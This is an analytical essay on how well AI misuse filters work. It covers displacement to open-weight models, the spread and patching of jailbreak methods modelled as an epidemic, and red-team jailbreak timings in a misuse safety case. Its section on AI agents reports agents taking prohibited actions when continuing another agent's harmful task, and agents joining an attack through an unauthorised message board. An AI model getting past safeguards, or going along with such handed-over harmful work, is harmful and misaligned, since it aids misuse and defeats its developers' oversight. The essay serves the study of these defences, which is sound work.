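With an all-or-nothing filter, the figures in the middle column would also hold after ten attempts. So a developer who doesn't know which kind of protection a filter gives can't tell whether to improve the filter or extend it to more attempts. Strict bans make wider coverage the better choice with either kind of filter, because they keep users close to a single attempt.

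Services with different filters each contribute their own share of what remains. Here is another illustration that comes to 24%:

| Service | Share of misuse attempts | Efficacy of its filter | Misuse remaining, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 98% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| C | 20% | no filter | 20 |

If A made its filter perfect, 23% of misuse would remain, while the total would drop to 6% if C installed a filter only as good as B's. A has the most misuse attempts and the best filter, so it can do the least to reduce the misuse that remains.

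### Displacement

These figures assume that a blocked user causes no harm elsewhere. In reality, some users move to a service or model without the filter, which is called displacement. Let d be the share of blocked misuse that moves, and u the usefulness of the unfiltered model for it, relative to the filtered one. The share of misuse that remains is then:

1 − cE(1 − du)

In the first illustration, the filters block 76% of misuse. If half of the blocked misuse moves to a model that is half as useful, this adds back a quarter of the 76 points, or 19 points, and the remaining misuse rises from 24% to 43%. Attempts that went to unfiltered services from the start still count in full, because those users had presumably found a model that was good enough.

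The result depends heavily on both values:

| Share of blocked misuse that moves | Other model 25% as useful | Other model 50% as useful | Other model equally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 32% |
| 50% | 34% | 43% | 62% |
| 100% | 43% | 62% | 100% |

Displacement reduces the benefit of every improvement to 1 − du of what it would otherwise be. With d and u both at 50%, raising efficacy to 99% lowers the remaining misuse only from 43% to 41%, while raising coverage to 90% lowers it to 36%. Extra coverage might lower it further, because each newly filtered service leaves blocked users one less place to go.

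Usefulness here is an average over tasks. For a single task, u is 1 if both models can do it, even if the filtered model is much better at everything else, and 0 if only the filtered model can do it. A model that is "half as useful" could therefore be fully adequate for half of the blocked tasks and useless for the rest.

Some displacement happens within a single service. When Claude Fable 5 sends a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8, every blocked user automatically moves to a less useful model. The developer can still see the exchange and ban the account, so rerouting may be safer than a refusal that drives the user to a model nobody monitors.

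### Open-weight models

The main alternatives without an enforceable filter are open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that classifiers, monitoring and bans all require control over access, which the developer permanently loses once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo it easily.

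This weakness was already known when GPT-4 was a leading model. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* noted at the time that users of an open model could switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code. It also mentioned a study that removed the safety training of several Llama models for less than $200. Removing harmful material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because a model can't simply reproduce material it wasn't trained on, but developers have to do this before they train the model.

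In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a cyber task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Leaky protection offers very little when users have no account to lose and nobody counts their attempts.

How useful these models are to a blocked user depends partly on how far they lag behind the best filtered ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka measures the lag by finding when a public proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has tracked the lag since early 2025, in general and for cyber tasks.

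| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | about 3 months |

The general lag has stayed at three to four months for about a year, but the trend for cyber is less clear. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so its figure of 4 to 7 months meant the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of that range, but it comes from different tests. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

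One of them soon came close. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison. However, Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

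Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on these networks than GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5 on one of them, but someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A low price can make up for some of the lag, at least on tasks where repeated tries help.

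The lag means that filters can delay misuse of a new ability even where they can't prevent it for good. Suppose only one model has the ability, and its filter stops 95% of attempts to misuse it, so 5% of the misuse remains. If an open-weight model later matches that ability and half of the blocked misuse moves to it, the share remaining rises to 52.5%, even though the filter still stops 95% of attempts on the first model.

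How people use the delay then matters as much as the filter. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Once a defender repairs a vulnerability, attackers cannot exploit it, whatever model they use. Repairs therefore lower h in the formula h(1 − cE), where h is the harm that would occur without any filter.

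### What attackers use

Attackers use open-weight models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally written to test an organisation's defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs send requests to a model. One of these testing tools was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

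An attacker who runs an open-weight model is outside the filters' coverage. A reseller's customer escapes the ban but usually still sends requests through the developer's filter, so coverage doesn't fall. A stronger filter would therefore hinder resellers' customers but not users of open-weight models.

Martin gives no figures for how many attackers took each route, so the NCSC's account can't be used to estimate c. The account also doesn't establish displacement, because attackers may have chosen open-weight models because they are cheap, without ever encountering a filter. Their attempts would then belong to the uncovered share.

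The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI let the attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. For attacks like these, a model several months behind the best is evidently good enough, so u may be close to 1. For a project that needs the newest abilities, u could be much lower.

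Many malicious users stay with filtered services. Anthropic's account of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covers misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy the model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model. Strong filters may have pushed attackers towards Anthropic's weaker models, but Fable was available for at most three months of that period. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is.

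### Users who give up

Not every blocked user looks for another model. Studies of crime prevention have usually found that displacement is partial. When one target becomes harder, some offenders move to another, but others commit fewer crimes, because they had acted on an easy opportunity or because the alternatives take more effort. Some people who send harmful requests to a chatbot are probably also acting on impulse or out of curiosity. The comparison is limited because switching to another AI service can take minutes and carries less risk than a burglary in an unfamiliar street.

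The trade in resold and stolen accounts is evidence that the alternatives to Claude are not as good. People who pay a middleman for access to Claude could run an open-weight model instead, so they presumably expect Claude to be worth the extra cost and trouble, which means u is below 1 for them. However, many of these buyers live in countries where Claude is unavailable and may have no harmful purpose, and those who do have a harmful purpose have not given up on getting access.

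The users who would do the least harm are likely to be the ones who most often give up. Someone with a passing idea may stop at the first refusal, while a determined group with money and technical skill can run its own model on rented hardware. If a filter stops 100 casual users and two serious groups, and only the groups move elsewhere, d is about 2% when each user counts equally, but it could be close to 100% when users are weighted by the damage they would do. Estimates of displacement should therefore weight misuse by its severity.

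A developer can't measure displacement from its own records, because users stop sending requests whether they give up or move to another service. Researchers would also need records from the other services. For instance, they could check whether misuse of open-weight models hosted by companies rises when a large filtered service tightens its rules. This would still miss users who run a model on their own computers.

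## Can ways past a filter spread instead?

Misuse can spread between users through methods for getting past filters. Someone who finds a method can post it online, and others can copy it without searching for their own. That person could also share the answer they got, but this helps only people who want that particular answer, while a universal jailbreak helps anyone with a harmful request in the same domain.

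### How methods circulate

The most detailed evidence is from the first year of ChatGPT. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts that people had shared for getting past models' safeguards between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting methods for more than 100 days.

The team sorted the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The larger families were each shared by an average of 24 accounts, across seven sites or forums, over 208 days. Methods usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached other websites about 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other to keep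 it off public sites, where developers might notice it.

Many of the methods in circulation rarely work. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 43% of the methods it tracked appeared first on Discord. Those methods succeeded in only 2.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for methods from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. In Shen's earlier tests, shared prompts succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5. The two studies used different questions and models, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop is due to better safeguards.

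Some people sell access to a method instead of publishing it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool don't have to learn the method themselves.

### How fast developers patch

Developers publish little about how quickly they fix these weaknesses. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports and publish how long fixes take for each model. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. They also found that both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal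 jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

One recent fix has public dates. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed it had learned of a way past the safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), with the new classifier that Poireault describes. Those 19 days are a poor guide to patching speed, because the model's return also depended on the government. Nobody could use the method on Fable 5 during that time, because the model was switched off.

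A patch may also block only one version of a method. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen's group tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. The group then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

Developers can prepare for such variants. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a language model writes many variations on a single observed jailbreak, and the developer uses them to update the safeguards. Generating more variations generally strengthened the defence.

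*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how much broader patches can reduce the testing needed. Suppose testers find attacks by drawing at random from N possible ones. When k attacks remain unpatched, finding one of them takes N/k draws on average. Patching 1,000 attacks one at a time therefore takes about 7,500 draws on average, including 1,000 for the last attack. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each patch stops a whole family, the average falls to 29 draws. If each patch works only half the time, the average doubles to about 59.

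Regular retraining can also help a filter keep up with new jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on later ones. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In a test with a stricter limit on false refusals, weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most jailbreak methods changed gradually, and the researchers warn that such retraining can fail against a completely new kind of attack.

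### A model of spreading methods

An epidemic model can describe this spread if the "infected" are users who know a working method. Let a be the number of new users each of them passes it to per day, and D the average number of days before a patch stops a user's version from working. While few people know the method, the number who do, K, changes at the rate:

dK/dt = (a − 1/D)K

If each user passes a way past the filter to a others per day, and patches take D days, the method's reproduction number is aD. Suppose that a is 0.5. If patches take ten days, each user passes the method to 0.5 × 10 = 5 others, so it spreads. If they take one day, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the method dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 users, including the first. The method can keep spreading only if patches take longer than 1/a days, which is two days in this example.

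Incomplete patches lengthen D. If the developer issues a patch every day but each patch stops only half of the versions still in use, a version keeps working for two days on average, and the reproduction number is exactly 1.

This model assumes that versions fail at different times, which is plausible if users reword the method. If a single patch stops every version at once, there is no threshold, and the number of users who know the method grows to e^(aD) by the time of the patch. That is about 148 users if the patch comes after ten days, 90 after nine days, and fewer than two after one day.

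Several parts of the epidemic model therefore apply again, including exponential growth and indirect protection. Patching a method quickly prevents misuse by people who have not yet heard of it as well as by those already using it. However, a patch gives users no immunity, so they can adopt the next method as easily as the last.

Vaccinating more people lowers the reproduction number to R0(1 − ce), but the formula for methods doesn't contain coverage, c. Extending a filter to an unfiltered service gives users with harmful aims a reason to learn a way past it, so wider coverage could even raise a. Wider coverage still prevents misuse by people who have no working method.

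If services share a filter, a method that beats it works on all of them. Different filters may contain the spread, but only if methods that beat one don't also beat the others. In Shen's tests, prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on three other models that normally refused many harmful requests. The most effective prompts for each model succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time.

Lowering a filter's miss rate makes new ways past it harder to find, but doesn't slow the spread of one that already works. Bans don't stop that spread either if users share methods on other sites.

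The value of a is unknown. Shen's group counted the accounts that posted methods, not the people who read and used them. One post on a popular site might reach thousands of people in a day, and most of the spread would then be over before even a fast patch arrived.

Developers can measure their own patching more directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer that patches every 24 hours. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes variations on it and gives them to other testers. The developer can then measure how much those testers achieve before the next patch, without waiting for each to find a jailbreak.

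### Can imperfect vaccines favour more dangerous germs?

Germs change as they spread, and a vaccine can affect which strains do best. In 2001, Gandon and colleagues proposed that some imperfect vaccines favour strains with higher virulence, meaning more harm to unvaccinated hosts. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains the theory. A strain that multiplies faster passes to more hosts per day, but it also tends to kill its host sooner, which ends its spread from that host. If a vaccine keeps infected hosts alive without stopping them from passing the germ on, faster-multiplying strains no longer cut their spread short in this way.

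A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Let v be the rate at which a strain kills unvaccinated hosts, and k the rate at which infections end for other reasons. Suppose the strain's transmission rate is proportional to √v, so extra virulence brings diminishing returns. If the vaccine prevents a share m of deaths and everyone has it, the strain's reproduction number is proportional to:

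√v / (k + (1 − m)v)

The most successful strain has v = k/(1 − m), which equals k without a vaccine. With a vaccine that prevents 80% of deaths (m = 0.8), the most successful strain would kill unvaccinated hosts five times as fast.

A vaccine that only makes infection less likely doesn't have this effect in the model. It reduces every strain's reproduction number by the same proportion, so the same strain still has the highest one. In research on virulence, "leaky" often describes any vaccine that lets vaccinated hosts pass the germ on. The term has a different meaning in the models of repeated exposure.

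*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested part of the theory on Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes tumours in chickens. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970. The vaccines prevent illness, but vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and shed it in dust.

The first experiment used 200 chicks in ten groups of 20. Each of five strains infected one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group. The mildest strain killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Vaccinated birds shed less virus each day but lived much longer, so in total they shed several orders of magnitude more of the deadliest strain than unvaccinated birds.

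In the second experiment, ten infected birds shared a space with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. When the infected birds were also unvaccinated, the two deadliest strains killed them before any healthy bird caught the virus. When the infected birds were vaccinated, they survived for at least 30 days, and every healthy bird caught the virus and died. A third, slightly less lethal strain spread from both groups, but sooner from vaccinated birds.

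Vaccinating hens had a similar effect through the antibodies they passed to their chicks. In another experiment, with commercial chickens, the deadliest strain infected all the healthy birds, vaccinated or not. Vaccination kept these birds alive and extended the time they were infectious by about two weeks.

These results show that vaccination can keep a very lethal strain in circulation, but not that it caused such strains to evolve. Read and colleagues point out that farming changed over the same period. Broiler chickens' lifespans halved, for example, which would also favour faster-killing strains. A more severe form of the disease had appeared by the 1950s, before there was any vaccine. A later review, *Livestock disease resilience*, found that direct evidence of vaccines making the virus more virulent was still lacking.

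Vaccination can also make birds pass on milder infections. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* tested whether the lower dose of virus from vaccinated birds protects their companions. Unvaccinated birds that caught the virus from vaccinated birds fell ill less often and shed less virus than those that caught it from unvaccinated birds.

Bull and Antia (2022) argue in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the theory relies heavily on one particular trade-off between transmission, death and recovery. If something other than the host's death limits transmission, keeping hosts alive gives lethal strains less of an advantage. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a vaccine that neutralises a germ's toxin can instead favour milder strains, because the germ still uses resources to make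 a toxin that no longer helps it.

Human vaccines have apparently not made their target diseases more virulent. Read and colleagues note that most of these vaccines block transmission, are not widely used or are fairly new, so the lack of an increase is only limited evidence against the theory.

### Do filters select for stronger methods?

A filter blocks weak methods and leaves the stronger ones in use, so it selects among methods. However, this selection resembles a different kind of evolution from the one in the Marek's experiments. *Understanding the traits underlying vaccine-driven virulence evolution in malaria parasites* distinguishes between changes that stop the immune system from recognising a germ and changes in traits such as how fast it multiplies. A new way past a filter is more like the first kind, because it works by making a harmful exchange harder to recognise.

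Selection can happen without transmission between users. One person can try 50 methods, keep the best and improve it, as Anthropic's automated attacker does. In the mouse malaria experiments described in the virulence review, researchers likewise moved the parasites from host to host themselves, 18 times in a row. Read and colleagues note that immunity still promoted virulence in such experiments, even though the host's death could not affect which parasites moved on. Transmission is needed for one user to improve on a method that another user found. Large families of shared prompts suggest that this happens.

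The evidence that filters drive this process is weaker. Shared prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. The oldest large family stopped spreading in October, while a family of more elaborate prompts lasted longer. This would fit filters selecting for stronger prompts, but a longer prompt isn't necessarily a stronger one. Shen's group also found that the newest families were not always the most effective.

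The rise in misses in Piet's study doesn't prove selection by the detector either, because the prompts dated from 2023 and their writers had never faced that detector. The prompts may have changed in response to other safeguards, or because people came up with new ideas.

Stronger methods of getting past filters would mainly threaten services with weaker filters, much as the deadliest Marek's strains threaten unvaccinated birds. These methods wouldn't make an unfiltered model more dangerous, because its users don't need them. Methods that are better at evasion may also produce less useful answers. In tests by Cunningham's group, methods that got past filters made the model's answers less accurate.

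The Marek's vaccine keeps the host alive, and a filter does nothing quite like that. The nearest equivalent may be a developer blocking harmful requests but leaving the account open, which gives the user time to refine a method. This is only an analogy, but it suggests another possible benefit of banning accounts.

### When harmful instructions spread between AI agents

One AI agent can literally transmit harmful instructions to another, which may then act on them and pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread this way. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to promote an idea, such as protecting whales or giving AI power over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among agents running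 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In the other setting, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread once an agent meets more than 1/p others. The ideas often became milder as agents rephrased them. In some chains, the original content faded but the messages kept spreading just as well, so they didn't have to stay harmful to spread.

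A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete immunity. The share of agents warned matters again, because a warned agent neither adopts the idea nor passes it on. If each agent would otherwise pass an idea to five others, a fully effective warning would have to reach 80% of agents to prevent an epidemic, the same threshold as for a perfect vaccine.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a compartment model in which agents are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. In its simplest form, R0 is the number of agents that receive an infected agent's work, multiplied by the probability that each goes along with it. Recovered agents can become susceptible again.

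An experiment tested four models on 20 simulated tasks to estimate how readily agents go along with harmful work. The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases where they had to continue a harmful task that another agent seemed to have begun. The experiment tested only one handover at a time, so it didn't show that an outbreak would follow. Even agents that always go along with harmful work can't sustain an epidemic if each passes it to fewer than one other agent on average.

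Wu and colleagues also cite an investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. It is unclear whether the agents passed on the board's location or found it independently.

Developers can reduce contact between agents as well as make the agents more resistant. In one test by Wu's group, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network, and disabling the receiving environment's network access stopped this. But removing the original source may come too late. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a case in which a group of agents still failed after a defence had dealt with the original attackers, because agents they had infected went on spreading the harmful instructions. The paper's own defence therefore looks for both attackers and infected agents.

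## How much harm does a partly effective filter prevent?

The harm a filter prevents depends on its miss rate and on what people do with the harmful answers they get. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attempts. If a single answer is enough and blocked users try again, the filter may prevent almost no harm. If a project needs fifty answers and most people give up after a few refusals, the same filter may prevent nearly all of the harm. To quantify the harm, a developer also has to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, what they could have done without the model, and how much damage each success would cause.

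Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues combine these estimates in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Theirs is about a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice works alone, with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the field, and spends more than two weeks on the project. The paper calls such a project a "misuse attempt", but "project" is clearer because each one involves many attempts to get an answer.

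### Measuring protection in time

The developer starts by measuring how much time the safeguards cost a misuser:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of a project.
2. Red-teamers, whom the developer pays to attack the safeguards, try to get these requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
3. The developer plots each red-teamer's progress through the requests against the time they have spent.
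4. The developer adds time for the bans they would have received.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

Red-teamers don't lose their accounts, because they would then spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a separate team tests how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. In this model, a ban therefore delays a project but never ends it.

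The patch schedule also needs adjusting for the test, because patches come only once a day. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next patch, while a real misuser could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer also patches after every three answered requests.

The red-teamers should be faster than a novice because they are skilled, earn more if they succeed, and can start with the easiest requests. Using their times should therefore make the risk estimate too high. Clymer and colleagues prefer errors in that direction, but they warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

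### From time to risk

The next step is to turn the delay into a risk. Let a be the expected number of projects per year and D the expected damage from each success. People differ in how many days they will spend before giving up, and f(t) is the probability density of that time. If p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends t days, the expected harm per year is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

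In words, this is the number of projects, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The developer calculates it three times, with a different success curve each time:

- p₀(t), if nobody has the assistant
- p₁(t), if people have the assistant without safeguards
- p₂(t), if they have it with safeguards

The harm that the guarded assistant adds, called its uplift, is R₂ − R₀. Experts estimate p₀ directly and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p₁. The red-team results then give p₂. Suppose a misuser with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests per day, and let E(r) be the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then:

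p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

For example, a misuser who makes three requests a day takes ten days to make 30 without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 12 days, the misuser's chance of success after 22 days is the same as it would have been after ten without them.

The paper's formula for R₀ contains p₁ where p₀ seems to belong. As printed, it would compare the guarded assistant with an unguarded one instead of with no assistant. Because safeguards can only slow people down in this model, the uplift could never exceed zero and every assistant would look safe.

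R₀ is the risk without this assistant, so it should include the risk from other models. As open-weight models improve, R₀ rises and the uplift from a guarded assistant shrinks, even if total harm is growing.

The model has six main assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of projects per year is fixed, and they start at times spread evenly over the year.
- Each project succeeds or fails independently of the others.
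- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time a project takes.
- Misusers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards.
- They want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. That is harder for some assumptions than for others. A strong filter might discourage people from starting at all, in which case the model understates its benefit. The model could overstate the benefit if the fourth assumption fails because an assistant makes something possible that a novice could never have done, however long they spent.

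The same equation can include defences outside the AI system. For example, better emergency planning might lower D, and software repairs would lower all three success curves.

### What a delay prevents

Suppose a project takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant and 60 days with no assistant, and everyone who works that long succeeds. People give up at a constant rate, after 20 days on average, so the share still working after t days is exp(−t/20).

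| Situation | Days needed | Successes per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 37 |
| Safeguards add 20 days | 40 | 14 |
| Safeguards add 40 days | 60 | 5 |

Adding 20 days prevents 63% of successes, although everyone willing to spend 40 days still succeeds. The unguarded assistant adds 32 successes to the five that would have happened without it, while the guarded one adds about nine, so the safeguards prevent 73% of the uplift.

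With more than 40 days of delay, misusers would do better to work without the assistant. The formula for p₂ assumes that they keep making the same requests anyway, so it would put their chance of success below p₀ and give the assistant a negative uplift.

If people give up at a constant rate, after m days on average, a delay of d days multiplies the number of successes by exp(−d/m), however long the project already was. Each extra day therefore deters the same fraction of those who remain. Real misusers probably vary more in how quickly they give up. Suppose that 90% of them give up after ten days on average and the other 10% after 110 days, so the overall average is still 20. The first 20 days of delay then prevent 58% of successes, but another 20 days prevent only 30% of the rest. With a constant rate, each 20-day delay would prevent 63% of the remaining successes.

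This is because impatient people give up first. In this example, the persistent 10% of people account for 41% of successes without safeguards and 81% with a 20-day delay. If persistent people also tend to do more damage, harm falls by a smaller percentage than the number of successes does. A model with a single value for D would leave out this effect.

Delays can vary between people too. If half of the misusers get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 40 days, the average delay is 20 days, but 21 projects in 100 succeed, compared with 14 if everyone needed 20 days. The average delay among red-teamers can therefore overstate how much harm the safeguards prevent, especially if some misusers can copy a method from the internet.

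### How long testers need

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the safety case, has published some of the times needed for such a calculation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the older model. Finding one for the newer model took more than seven hours and required a new method. With these jailbreaks, the older model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the newer model with 89%.

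By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards, so disguising requests doesn't always make the answers much worse. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

The times also varied a lot with what the testers attacked:

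| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different kinds of misuse | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Different kinds of access | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

For biological misuse, the time needed also differed about tenfold between two companies' recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

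The most recent jailbreak times are for cyber misuse. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

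The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Safeguards have changed again since then. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no times. Resistance can also fall between versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's statement that jailbreak resistance had worsened in the November models and that it adjusted what they refuse.

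These times would differ for an ordinary misuser, because AISI's testers are specialists and may have privileged access. During earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some enforcement.

Even so, a few hours of expert work is a short delay compared with a project that lasts weeks. In the illustration where people give up at a constant rate, a seven-hour delay would prevent only about 4% of successes. The figure would be 35% if a novice took ten times as long, or if an expert had to find ten different methods, at seven hours each, because the developer kept patching the old ones.

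The effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000, so a $14,000 jailbreak would be expensive but possible.

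FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict AISI's. OpenAI had already fixed the attacks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI can only show that its own attacks failed. Neither organisation measured how long real misusers are willing to keep trying, which affects the amount of harm just as much.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

A jailbreak that appears after release could remove the delay for many misusers at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone on a chosen day and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Projects start at random times and advance slowly before the jailbreak. Those already under way when it appears keep their progress and continue faster. To model this, the researchers find the point on the curve p₁ that matches a project's current chance of success and follow the curve from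 there.

With the paper's example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The hypothetical developer has promised to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. The paper's printed code appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the researchers ran the same code, they overstated the risk, and the true interval would be longer than three months.

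However, the interval depends heavily on how long projects take. In the illustration above, the safeguards double a project's length from 20 days to 40. If they failed, the rate of successes would double immediately, because people who had almost finished would advance twice as fast. With 100 projects a year, about 2.5 would succeed in the first 20 days after the failure, compared with 0.7 if the safeguards had held. A developer who took a month to respond would prevent none of these.

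The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone to start a project. Clymer's group recognises that a one-month response is too slow if misusers can cause large-scale harm within days, and leaves such threats to future work. The group also thinks this kind of safety case is hard to make when a misuser needs only a few answers.

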